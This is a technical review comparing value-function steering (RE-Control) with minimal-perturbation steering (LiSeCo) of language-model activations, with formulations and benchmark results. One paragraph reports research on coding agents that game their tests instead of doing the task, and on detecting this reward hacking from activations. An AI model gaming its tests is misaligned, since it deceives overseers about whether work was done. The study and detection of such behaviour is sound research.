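# Steering language models through their activations: value-function guidance (RE-Control) and minimal perturbation (LiSeCo) compared

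## Editing a model's activations, and two ways to choose the edit

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, by altering its activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. The model's trained weights stay the same. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts steering with fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and with prompting, which changes only the input text. Steering is also easy to undo, because the model returns to its original behaviour once the operator stops altering the activations.

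Steering a model this way requires choosing which direction to push its activations in, and how hard. Two methods from 2024 make these choices using optimal control, the mathematics of guiding a system that changes step by step. RE-Control, introduced by Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, edits activations to increase a predicted reward. LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control), introduced by Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) in *LiSeCo*, makes the smallest change that brings an internal score within limits set by the user.

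### From a prompt to the next token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, the list has 1,600 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In the usual description of a transformer, the design behind nearly all such models, each layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023, *Inference-Time Intervention*). Attention heads inside the layer bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network does the rest of the computation.

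The vector h(i, ℓ) at token i after layer ℓ is called an activation, or hidden state. In a model with L layers, h(i, L) is the last-layer hidden state. The model multiplies it by a matrix M to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. The model then draws token i + 1 at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next position.

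An edit is a vector u(i, ℓ) added to an activation h, so the model continues its computation from h + u. The perturbation size is the Euclidean length of the edit, ‖u‖.

The effect of an edit depends on the layer where it is made. An edit at a middle layer passes through all the layers above it, and it can also affect the processing of later tokens through the attention heads. An edit at the last layer passes only through M. Since M(h + u) = Mh + Mu, it adds Mu to the next-token scores and can affect the rest of the response only by changing which token is sampled. Kong and colleagues edit only this last vector in their experiments, although their framework allows more. Cheng and Amo Alonso leave the choice of layers open and cite earlier findings that steering works best in the middle layers.

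### Reading a concept from an activation

Steering a model towards or away from something requires a way to measure it inside the model. The simplest is a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed these probes for studying what each layer of a network contributes. A probe is a vector of weights w, fitted to labelled examples. Its score for an activation h is ν(w · h), where the dot product w · h measures how far h extends along the direction w, and ν is an increasing function such as the sigmoid, which converts the result to a probability.

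Li and colleagues fitted one probe to each attention head of LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best one classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly.

Activations with the same probe score lie on a flat surface perpendicular to w. The allowed region, where the score is between α_min and α_max, is therefore a slab between two parallel surfaces.

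All this assumes that a direction can represent a concept, which is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some features are. The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues would prefer that researchers make the claim for a specific model, layer, feature and dataset.

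Their Othello example shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. Probes on a model trained on records of the board game classified pieces as "black or white" with only 62–75% accuracy, but as "mine or yours" with 99%.

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering needs only approximate linear structure, stable enough for an edit to have a predictable effect. The hypothesis can therefore fail for weekdays and still be useful for toxicity. A more serious problem is that a good probe shows that the information is present, which Lee and colleagues stress is separate from whether the model uses it when producing its output. Li and colleagues saw a similar gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where probe accuracy on LLaMA-7B exceeded the accuracy of the model's own answers by about 40 percentage points.

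RE-Control instead starts from a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt with a finished response and returns a number for how well the response fits human preferences. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the network is trained to score that response higher than the other. Reward models are usually used for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, but Kong and colleagues use an existing one, built on LLaMA-7B, for steering.

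The reward is zero until the response is complete, so the reward model alone gives no guidance partway through, such as at token 12 of 200. RE-Control therefore trains a small value function to predict the final reward from the current activation.

### The fixed push

Steering by activations predates both methods by several years. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues steered a GPT-2 model with small attribute classifiers, some of them just lists of topic words. At every token, they computed which way to move the model's stored record of earlier tokens (the "keys and values" that attention reads) to raise the classifier's score, then moved it that way. They typically repeated this three to ten times before drawing the next token. They warned that, without a constraint, these updates soon produce unrealistic text that the classifier wrongly scores highly,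 so they added a term that keeps the next-token probabilities close to those of the unedited model. The edit depended on the current state of the text, and each update required a backward pass through the network.

The best-known methods of 2023 dropped the backward pass and mostly dropped the dependence on the current state. Inference-Time Intervention, from Li and colleagues, picks the attention heads with the most accurate probes and shifts each head's activations by a set amount at every token. On Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA, this raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. Pushing harder for truthfulness reduced helpfulness. Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing the right strength, so they left users to find it by trial and error.

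Activation Addition, introduced by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), computes its edit from two prompts. It subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplies the difference by a constant and adds it at one layer. With this edit, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages the differences over hundreds of pairs and adds the result at every position after the prompt.

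*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave this kind of work its broader name. It also criticized steering vectors for pushing activations in the same direction whatever the input. One of its alternatives runs each input under two contrasting prompts and uses the difference between the resulting activations as the edit. This did significantly better but required extra computation for every input. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 papers and found that plain vector addition was still the most popular way to edit activations, and that most methods made the same edit for every input.

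Both control-based methods address shortcomings of steering with a fixed vector. Kong and colleagues object that a fixed vector ignores how each token changes what comes next, which calls for a method that predicts how the response will unfold. Cheng and Amo Alonso object that the vector is applied without checking whether it is needed, so a sentence that is already polite is pushed as hard as a rude one. Avoiding this requires a test of the current state.

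### Two problems from optimal control

Optimal control deals with a system that has a state, which changes from step to step, and a control input, which an operator chooses. The objective is the quantity the operator wants to maximise or minimise, and a constraint is a condition that must hold regardless of its effect on the objective. For a heated house, the state is the indoor temperature and the control input is the power sent to the boiler. The operator could maximise comfort minus the price of the fuel, or burn as little fuel as possible under the constraint that the temperature stays between 18 and 21 degrees. These two problems will often call for different boiler settings.

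RE-Control poses the first kind of problem. Over a response of N tokens, with edits at the last layer, it is to choose u(1, L), …, u(N, L) so as to

maximise E[R] − λ Σᵢ ‖u(i, L)‖²

where R is the reward for the finished response, E[R] is its average over the random draws of tokens, and λ is a number that sets how heavily size counts against an edit.

LiSeCo poses the second kind. At each token i, for a chosen set of layers, it is to choose the edits u(i, ℓ) so as to

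minimise Σ_ℓ ‖u(i, ℓ)‖²

subject to α_min ≤ ν(w_ℓ · (h(i, ℓ) + u(i, ℓ))) ≤ α_max at every chosen layer

where w_ℓ is the probe for layer ℓ.

| | RE-Control | LiSeCo |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as good | high expected reward for the whole response | a small edit |
| What holds the edit back | a penalty on its squared size | the size is itself the thing minimised |
| What must hold | nothing | the probe score lies within the bounds |
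| What the user sets | λ, a rate of exchange between reward and size | α_min and α_max, in units of the attribute |
| One step | one token | one layer |
| Source of randomness | the draw of each token | none within a pass through the layers |

Both problems include the squared size of the edit. RE-Control treats it as a penalty to weigh against expected reward, while LiSeCo minimizes it subject to a constraint on the score. As an edit shrinks, its squared size shrinks faster, so RE-Control's best edit is nonzero whenever some direction raises expected reward. LiSeCo makes no edit if the score is already within bounds.

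The methods also differ in what the user has to set. Most people could discuss a LiSeCo limit such as "keep the estimated probability of toxicity below 0.2", but RE-Control's λ is hard to interpret without seeing how it changes the text.

Both methods solve their stated problems approximately. RE-Control takes a few small gradient steps that increase its value function instead of using an explicit penalty, and LiSeCo solves for each layer separately because the joint problem is too hard to solve quickly.

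*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that popular steering methods already correspond to proportional controllers, a basic type of feedback in which the correction is proportional to the measured error. RE-Control and LiSeCo differ from these methods in having an explicit objective for the edit to optimise.

Both papers write t for the time step and T for the last one, but Kong and colleagues use t to count tokens, while Cheng and Amo Alonso use it to count layers. In the RE-Control paper, h is the stored keys and values, and o is the last-layer hidden state. The paper calls o the "logit", following Dathathri and colleagues, though the word usually means one of the vocabulary scores that come after M. In the LiSeCo paper, x is the activation and θ is the edit. Here, i indexes tokens and ℓ indexes layers, so RE-Control's o_t becomes h(i, L) and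 LiSeCo's x_t becomes h(i, ℓ). Both kinds of edit are written u.

"Optimal" also covers a different span in each method, because RE-Control's time steps are tokens and LiSeCo's are layers. RE-Control's objective runs to the end of the response, so a reward that arrives a hundred tokens later can justify an edit now. LiSeCo's objective runs only to the last layer and starts afresh at the next token. Its probe scores only the text so far, not what the model will write next.

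## RE-Control: raising a learned estimate of reward

People can often judge a finished answer without knowing what inside a model makes an answer good. A reward model turns such judgements into numbers, though sometimes a simple rule is enough. Kong and colleagues give the example of a summary that earns a reward of 1 if it has fewer than ten words and 0 otherwise. At the third word, the final length doesn't exist yet, so a probe can't read it, and any edit has to rely on a prediction of how the response will end. The need for this prediction is the main reason to steer with a value function.

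Their other argument is that the model generates a response one token at a time, and the right push at one token may be pointless at the next. One of their prompts asks how to rise in an organisation by lying. Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA, gives the same first sixteen words with and without RE-Control. After that, the unsteered response lists tactics such as exaggerating one's skills, while the steered one warns that lying damages trust. This example is hand-picked, and random sampling alone can make two responses diverge like this. But it illustrates their objection to a fixed vector, which would push as hard on the sixteen words that needed no change as on the seventeenth.

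Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied coding agents that game their tests instead of doing the task, in transcripts of up to 120 turns. They describe steering every token uniformly as brittle over long contexts, and they found that activations swing sharply along a "hacking" direction shortly before a hack. Their method changes an activation only when it passes a threshold along that direction, and it uses no value function. Their work is also evidence for making edits depend on the current state, as both RE-Control and LiSeCo do, but it isn't evidence either way on whether edits should follow a prediction of reward.

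### The model as a dynamical system

A control problem needs a state, a record of the past complete enough that nothing earlier matters for what comes next. The text so far would qualify, but words can't be changed by small amounts, so Kong and colleagues use numbers that the model computes from the text. One part of their state is the cache c_i, which holds the keys and values for every token up to i at every layer (these "values" are unrelated to the value function). The other part is the last-layer hidden state h(i, L), written h_i from here on.

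One step of the system is then

y_{i+1} ~ softmax(M h_i)

(c_{i+1}, h_{i+1}) = f(c_i, y_{i+1})

where y_{i+1} is the next token and f is one run of the model on that token. Given the token, f is deterministic. The draw of the token therefore plays the part that noise plays in an ordinary control problem, such as gusts of wind hitting an aircraft. The prompt sets the starting state, and the process stops when the model draws a special end-of-response token.

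RE-Control adds a control input to this system by replacing h_i with h_i + u_i in the first line. The framework also allows an edit to the cache in the second line. Editing h_i is an unusual form of control because u_i changes the probabilities of the random draw, rather than correcting for its outcome afterwards as a pilot corrects for wind.

### What the value function estimates

Let r be the reward that arrives when the response ends. V(s_i) is the average of r over all the ways in which the unedited model might finish from the state s_i = (c_i, h_i). It satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

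V(s_i) = r, if the response has ended

V(s_i) = E[V(s_{i+1})], otherwise

The expectation is over the sampled next token. The equation has no discount factor, so a reward a hundred tokens away counts in full. It also implies that V stays constant on average as the unedited model generates text. Individual tokens raise or lower V, and an edit works by making the tokens that raise it more likely.

Suppose the model is about to choose between two continuations. One has probability 0.7 and ends in a reward of 2, and the other has probability 0.3 and ends in a reward of 6. Then

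V = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2

An edit that makes the two tokens equally likely raises this to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.0. It must close a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between their scores. The edit only makes the model more likely to choose the better continuation, which it could already have produced.

### Training on the model's own responses

Nobody can average over every possible ending, so Kong and colleagues train a small network V_φ, with weights φ, to approximate V. They let the unedited model answer each training prompt, score each response with the reward model, and keep the hidden states along the way. The training loss, summed over all tokens of all responses, is

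L = Σ (V_φ(s_i) − stop-grad(v_i))²

where the target v_i is V_φ(s_{i+1}) in the middle of a response and r at its end.

The prediction and its target usually come from the same network, so training could shrink the error by moving either one. The stop-gradient treats the target as a constant, so only the prediction moves. As a result, information about the reward spreads backwards from the end of the response, where the real reward is. If a response earns 6 and an untrained network predicts about 0 everywhere, only the final prediction has 6 as its target at first. As that prediction rises, it becomes a better target for the one before it, and so on towards the prompt. The network uses the same weights at every position, so in practice the predictions move together. Kong and colleagues train for 100 passes through the data.

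Reinforcement learning has used such targets for decades, under the name temporal-difference learning. Using the final reward as the target at every token would be simpler and wouldn't depend on the network's own early guesses, but it would be noisier, because one unlucky ending lowers the target for every state before it. However, the stop-gradient method isn't guaranteed to converge to the right answer with a neural network.

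Training with squared error pushes the network's prediction towards an average. If ten responses passed through exactly the same state, seven scoring 2 and three scoring 6, the prediction with the smallest total error would be 3.2. The training data contain no such repeats, because RE-Control samples one response per prompt. The network has to estimate the average by treating similar hidden states from different prompts as near-repeats. This seems reasonable with hundreds of thousands of prompts, but V's accuracy at any particular state depends on how well the network generalises.

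RE-Control also simplifies the value function's input. Policy iteration strictly requires the full state, including the cache, but Kong and colleagues give their network only h_i and report that this works well in practice. Since h_i already summarises the text well enough to predict the next token, it should also contain a good deal of information about where the response is heading. However, all the training activations come from the unedited model, so training never tests V on an activation that an edit has changed, or checks that raising V raises the reward.

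The value network takes little compute to run, but collecting its training data is more demanding. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models...*, point out that RE-Control used 349,000 prompts from one dataset, which adds to storage and training time. For Vicuna-7B, with up to 128 tokens per response and 4,096 half-precision numbers per token, storing all the hidden states would take up to about 370 gigabytes. Changing the language model or the reward model means training a new value function, though this is still much less work than fine-tuning the language model.

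Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, object that RE-Control trains its value network on single scores, although human preference data come in pairs. The reward model that produces those scores was already trained on such pairs, so their objection is really that the scores contain too little information about the comparison. They add two terms to the loss. The first is −log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected)), where σ is the sigmoid and V takes the final state of each response. It shrinks as the value of the preferred response rises relative to that of the rejected one. The second, meant to discourage overoptimisation, is the squared difference between the value of the model's own finished response and that of the preferred one. The rule for editing activations stays the same.

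### Why one round of policy iteration

In this setting, a policy is a rule that assigns an edit to every state. Policy iteration improves a policy in rounds. Each round estimates the value function of the current policy, then changes the policy to choose, in every state, the edit with the highest expected value at the next step. The rounds repeat until the policy stops changing. Kong and colleagues start from the policy of never editing and do only one round, to avoid moving the model far from its original states. A single round is also simpler because it needs only the value function of the unedited model, so they can collect every training response in advance.

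As a result, V estimates the reward as if no further edits will follow, although RE-Control edits every later token. If V were exact and no edit lowered the expected next value, making all the edits would still yield at least as much reward on average as making none. But V is learned and takes only part of the state as input, so this result motivates the method without guaranteeing that outcome.

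Offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recorded behaviour and can't try anything new, provides evidence for stopping early. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) uses nearly the same method as RE-Control. It estimates the value of the unchanged policy, then takes one improvement step at deployment. One step can't guarantee the best possible behaviour, but it limits the damage from overestimated values.

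Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared one round with many on simulated robots. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, the one-step method scored 83.3, against 53.0 for several full rounds and 54.2 for continual small updates. They trace the failures of repetition to two causes. As the policy changes, the recordings contain less and less of what it does, so the value estimates get worse. Each round also favours actions whose values are overestimated, and the next round builds on those errors. But on recordings of random behaviour by HalfCheetah, a running robot, one step scored only 6.9, against 16.3 for continual updates. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recommend a single step when the recorded behaviour is already fairly good but covers few of the possible actions.

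A chat model seems to fit that description. Its responses are mostly decent, and its unedited activations probably occupy a small part of the space that an edit could reach.

### The edit at each token

Once V is trained, steering takes three steps per token.

1. Run the model as usual to get h_i, and set u = 0.
2. Replace u with u + α∇V(h_i + u), and do this n times.
3. Compute the next-token probabilities from M(h_i + u) and draw a token.

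The gradient ∇V points in the direction that increases V fastest from the current point, and α sets how far each update moves along it. Computing the gradient requires a backward pass through only the value network. A full layer of that network has about 17 million weights, compared with 7 billion in the language model, so even dozens of updates per token are practical. The updates start again from u = 0 at the next token.

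RE-Control's ability to adapt depends on V being nonlinear. If V were linear, with V(h) = w · h + b, its gradient would be w everywhere, and n updates would always add the same vector, αn·w. Kong and colleagues use a method close to this as a baseline. They fit a linear regression that predicts reward from the hidden state after the prompt, then shift the activation along the regression's weights at every token. The extra layers in RE-Control's value network let the gradient's direction differ from one activation to the next.

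For the same reason, thirty updates of size 0.5 are not equivalent to one of size 15. A single large step follows the slope at the starting point, even if the slope changes along the way. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) analyze this effect in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* for policies updated to increase a fixed value estimate. When the total distance is small, splitting one step into K parts divides the leading error, measured against a smooth climb, by K.

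### A penalty that nobody computes

RE-Control's stated objective subtracts λ Σ ‖u_i‖² from the expected reward, but λ doesn't appear in the update. Kong and colleagues argue that taking a limited number of small steps has the same regularising effect, because it keeps u small. They describe the aim as improving the current state while staying close to it, rather than finding the maximum of V.

The two kinds of restraint do behave differently, as the earlier example shows. Suppose V is exact, and an edit of length 1 in the best direction shifts the gap between the two tokens' scores by 1. With α = 0.5, the updates go as follows:

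| Updates | Probability of the better continuation | V | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 3.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 3.58 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 4.05 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 5.70 | 3.38 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 5.92 | 4.78 |

With an explicit penalty and λ = 0.59, the best edit has length 0.85 and makes the odds even. Further updates would leave it there, because lengthening the edit would add more penalty than reward. Without the penalty, the edit keeps growing until it has been updated n times, a number the user chooses. Its length can't exceed αn times the steepest slope of V encountered during the updates. But that slope depends on the network and the scale of the rewards, so the same α and n can produce a small edit with one value function and a very large one with another. Kong and colleagues varied both settings and found that too large an edit ruins the text.

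They choose α and n on 1,000 held-out training prompts by maximising the sum of three scores, which measure the average reward, how little the text repeats itself, and how closely it relates to the prompt. The second and third scores can't exceed 1, whereas the reward has no fixed scale. The sum therefore reintroduces the trade-off that λ was meant to express, with a weighting that depends on the reward model's units.

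Kanai and colleagues keep the penalty explicit in the calculation. They add random Gaussian noise to the last-layer hidden states, score the finished responses, and shift the mean of the noise towards the samples with high rewards. Their objective penalises the divergence between the shifted and original noise. For noise of variance σ², this divergence equals Σ ‖u_i‖² / 2σ², which contains the same squared length as RE-Control's objective. Their method needs no value function, but it has to generate many complete responses to each prompt. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) also needs no separate value model, and replaces token-by-token edits with end-to-end gradient-based optimisation of the reward. Both methods do more of their computation when answering each prompt, whereas RE-Control does most of its computation once, when training V.

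### Settings in the published experiments

Kong and colleagues used two preference datasets. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training examples about helpfulness and harmlessness. Stanford's SHP has 349,000 examples from Reddit. Each contains a post and two comments, one of which users rated as more helpful. The value networks have two or three layers with a hidden width of 4,096.

| Dataset | Language model | Layers in V | Step size α | Updates per token n |
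|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B | 3 | 0.5 | 30 |
| HH-RLHF | Falcon-7B | 2 | 0.2 | 200 |
| SHP | Vicuna-7B | 2 | 1.0 | 50 |
| SHP | Llama3-8B | 2 | 1.0 | 30 |

In every case they edit only the last layer and cap responses at 128 tokens. A full-length response from Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF thus takes 3,840 gradient updates, and one from Falcon-7B takes 25,600. Vicuna-7B needs different settings on the two datasets, which also come with different reward models, so a user who changes the dataset or the reward model will probably have to tune them again. Ashrafi and colleagues kept the step sizes of 0.5 and 1.0 for the two datasets but used 100 updates for both.

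### Extensions that the authors propose

Kong and colleagues edit a small part of what their framework covers and suggest several ways to go further. One is to train a value function on every layer and edit the layer where predictions are most accurate on held-out data. Editing below the last layer, though, would require the model to recompute the layers above it. They also suggest confining edits to a few directions within a layer.

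A second extension would edit the cached keys and values. The cache grows with every token, but a simple network needs an input of fixed size, so Kong and colleagues propose weighting each cached value using the dot product of its key and a learned vector. The weighted sum, joined to h_i, would be the input to V. They expect this to improve performance but don't test it. An edit to the cache would remain for the rest of the response, so a bad one could do more lasting harm than a bad edit to h_i.

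The third concerns steering for several rewards at once. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and a single reward model fixes the balance between them before steering starts. With a separate value function for each reward, an operator could look for the Pareto frontier, the set of edits for which no reward can rise without another falling, and choose a point on it for each use. This would build on one of the method's advantages, that an operator can change the objective without changing the language model.

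The last is to run more rounds of policy iteration, perhaps with a training algorithm that provably converges. The warnings from offline reinforcement learning apply only in part, because the operator of a language model can collect new data. After the first round, the edited model can write new responses, the reward model can score them, and a second value function can learn from the results. That would address the shortage of relevant data, but it would require another large batch of responses. It wouldn't fix errors in the reward model, and each round could lead the edited model to exploit them further.

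Results from robotics don't make clear what to expect. Choi and colleagues trained chains of policies on nine simulated movement tasks, limiting how far each policy could move from the one before. When the total distance allowed was moderately large, chains of four scored 79.9 on average, compared with 41.9 for a single step of the same nominal size. When it was small, the scores were nearly equal. With a different type of policy, performance collapsed for longer chains on two tasks where a single step still did well.

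## What the tests of value-guided steering found

Kong and colleagues tested whether RE-Control makes chat models more helpful and less harmful, using test prompts from HH-RLHF and 1,000 from SHP. For SHP, they used UltraRM-13B as the reward model. They had tried a different one during peer review but dropped it because they found it unreliable.

The tests measured average reward, diversity (how little a response repeats itself) and coherence (how closely it relates to the prompt). The main measure was a win rate judged by GPT-4. For each of 300 random HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4 gave a score from 1 to 10 to the model's response and to the one people had preferred in the dataset. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the model's response scored higher. GPT-4 received the two responses in random order, with instructions to consider helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy and detail.

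### The methods it had to beat

The simplest baseline was a prompt describing the assistant as giving "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". The second was the fixed edit derived from a linear regression on reward.

The third, controlled decoding, changes how the model picks its next token and leaves the activations unchanged. It takes the most likely candidates, ten in these tests, and scores the text with each one added. Each candidate's total is its log-probability plus a weight times this score. With a weight of 1, a token with log-probability −1.0 and score 5.0 totals 4.0, so the method prefers a less likely token with log-probability −2.5 and score 6.8, which totals 4.3.

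One version scores text with an ordinary reward model, although such models learn from finished responses. It also needs a reward model that splits text into the same tokens as the language model, so it could not be used with Falcon and Llama 3. The other version, prefix-scored decoding, uses a network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. Kong and colleagues used RE-Control's own value network to make these predictions. The comparison between prefix-scored decoding and RE-Control is the most informative in the paper because both methods work from the same predictions and differ only in how they use them.

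The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | HH-RLHF, Falcon-7B | SHP, Vicuna-7B | SHP, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 57.6 | 42.3 | 40.3 | 56.3 |
| Fixed edit | 64.3 | 52.6 | 49.3 | 57.0 |
| Decoding with the reward model | 72.3 | – | 55.6 | – |
| Prefix-scored decoding | 74.6 | 49.6 | 41.0 | 64.0 |
| RE-Control | 75.6 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 71.0 |
| Prompting | 66.0 | 52.3 | 56.6 | 59.6 |
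| Prompting and prefix-scored decoding | 74.3 | 51.6 | 56.3 | 68.0 |
| Prompting and RE-Control | 80.3 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 77.0 |

RE-Control was also much faster than prefix-scored decoding. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, the unedited model took 0.60 hours, the fixed edit 0.65, RE-Control 0.85 and prefix-scored decoding 32.13. Prefix-scored decoding runs the language model on every candidate token, whereas RE-Control only computes gradients through a small network. RE-Control's overhead grows with the number of updates. Falcon, with 200 updates per token, took 1.93 hours instead of 0.67.

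### How much the win rates can settle

With 300 prompts, a win rate of 75.6% has a standard error of √(0.756 × 0.244 / 300), or about 2.5 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of 3.5 to 4 points if the samples are independent. RE-Control's one-point lead over prefix-scored decoding on Vicuna amounts to three prompts, too few to show which method is better. Its lead over the unedited model is at least 14.7 points in every setting, far too large to be chance. Its lead over the fixed edit is clear on Vicuna and Llama 3 but only 5.4 points on Falcon.

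Kong and colleagues report their main gains as relative percentages, with RE-Control plus prompting 7.6%, 19.0%, 12.4% and 13.2% ahead of the strongest baseline. In percentage points, these gains are 5.7, 10.0, 7.0 and 9.0.

The baselines could probably have done better. Kong and colleagues chose RE-Control's step size and number of updates on a validation set, but ran controlled decoding with its default settings. The effect of a weight of 1 on the predicted reward depends on the reward model's scale, which may be why prefix-scored decoding did well on HH-RLHF with Vicuna but had almost no effect on SHP with the same model. They tuned the strength of the fixed edit but applied it at the last layer, to match RE-Control, while the best-known fixed edits act on attention heads or middle layers. The result therefore favours adaptive edits over fixed ones at the last layer, but doesn't show how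 RE-Control compares with a good steering vector elsewhere in the model.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing: A Control Perspective* suggests that RE-Control combines better with prompting than decoding does because editing activations is more flexible than changing token probabilities. This can't be right for the edits it tested, which were made at the last layer. Those edits only shift the next-token scores, so a method that could set the scores freely could do everything they do. Different tuning seems a more likely explanation.

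### Reward and win rate come apart

The same reward model supplied the targets for training V, helped to choose the settings and scored the results. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, the average reward rose from 5.894 to 6.214. This increase is informative because V's predictions could have risen without any change in the reward of the finished text. But if the reward model has a systematic error, it affects all three uses, and only the GPT-4 evaluation is independent.

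A higher average reward did not always come with a higher win rate. On Falcon, prefix-scored decoding reached an average reward of 4.397, against 3.512 for RE-Control, but its win rate was 8.4 points lower. Its diversity was also lower than the unedited model's (0.648 against 0.705), so it may have raised the reward at the expense of text quality. The opposite happened on Vicuna, where decoding with the reward model lowered the average reward from 5.894 to 5.458 but raised the win rate by almost 15 points.

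Prompting compares better with RE-Control than the paper's discussion suggests. On SHP with Vicuna, the one-sentence prompt raised the average reward from −5.68 to −4.83, while RE-Control reached only −5.38, and their win rates were within two points. The prompt also achieved a higher reward than RE-Control with Falcon. RE-Control's advantage is that its gains largely add to those of the prompt. On Llama 3, prompting alone reached 59.6%, RE-Control alone 71.0%, and the two together 77.0%.

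### Against fine-tuning

Kong and colleagues also compared RE-Control with two ways of fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). PPO uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn a higher reward, while DPO trains it directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. Both used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. RE-Control had the highest average reward at 6.214, compared with 6.089 for PPO and 6.048 for DPO. Its diversity and coherence were also slightly higher.

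The RE-Control paper concludes that the method is a competitive alternative for people who lack the resources for fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning remains preferable when responses must be fast. But reward is not well suited to judging DPO, which never trains on the reward model's scores. The paper gives no win rates for this comparison.

Ashrafi and colleagues supplied some in 2026. They reran RE-Control with its official code, alongside DPO with LoRA, on Vicuna-7B and on Hermes-3-8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. They used 1,000 test prompts per dataset and three judges: Llama-3.3-70B, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5.1. Each cell gives the win rates from those judges, in that order:

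| Dataset and model | DPO | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 71.8 / 70.7 / 56.3 | 66.8 / 66.7 / 53.5 | 73.5 / 70.0 / 53.7 |
| SHP, Hermes-3-8B | 83.5 / 79.1 / 65.8 | 79.8 / 74.8 / 60.9 | 80.4 / 76.4 / 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 85.1 / 89.0 / 81.2 | 81.9 / 85.4 / 73.3 | 82.9 / 85.6 / 74.6 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes-3-8B | 86.8 / 78.7 / 75.8 | 85.5 / 84.0 / 73.1 | 85.7 / 84.3 / 73.6 |

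DPO beat RE-Control in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The most informative result is for HH-RLHF with Vicuna, the setting of the original comparison. RE-Control again earned a higher average reward than DPO there (−5.408 against −5.591 on UltraRM's scale), but all three judges preferred DPO, GPT-5.1 by 7.9 points. The original finding therefore held for reward but not for quality as these judges assessed it.

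### Adding preferences to the value function

The last column shows Pref-CTRL, in which Ashrafi and colleagues add a preference margin and a regulariser to the loss for training V.

Pref-CTRL scored higher than RE-Control in all twelve comparisons, but ten of the gains are below two points, and their size depends heavily on the judge. On SHP with Vicuna, the gain was 6.7 points with the Llama judge and 0.2 with GPT-5.1. Ashrafi and colleagues mark even the 0.2-point gain as statistically significant, which is hard to believe for a difference of two prompts in a thousand. A small real improvement seems likely, because the consistent direction of the gains is better evidence than any single number.

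Neither of the extra terms, the margin and the regulariser, was enough by itself. With the margin alone, Vicuna's average reward on HH-RLHF rose above RE-Control's, but its win rate with the DeepSeek judge fell from 85.4% to 82.5%. The paper reporting these results attributes this kind of loss to overoptimisation. With the regulariser alone, the average reward on SHP was lower than RE-Control's.

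The tests on HH-RLHF with Hermes-3-8B also included two simpler methods. Best-of-N draws N responses from the unedited model and returns the one with the highest reward. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) adds a steering vector only when the input's activations meet a condition. CAST scored 86.0%, 79.9% and 74.7% with the three judges, beating Pref-CTRL when Llama or GPT-5.1 was the judge and trailing it when DeepSeek was. A steering vector with a good rule for when to apply it may provide much of the value function's benefit. The results include no score for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much CAST or Pref-CTRL improves on it.

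### Prompts unlike the training data

Users will send prompts that a value function was not trained on, so Kong and colleagues took value functions trained on HH-RLHF and applied them to HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions. They used only GPT-4 to judge the responses because they expected the reward model to be inaccurate on unfamiliar prompts. HarmfulQA has no reference responses, so they measured the win rate against the unedited model. RE-Control with prompting had the highest win rate on both Vicuna and Falcon, ahead of the other methods with the same prompt.

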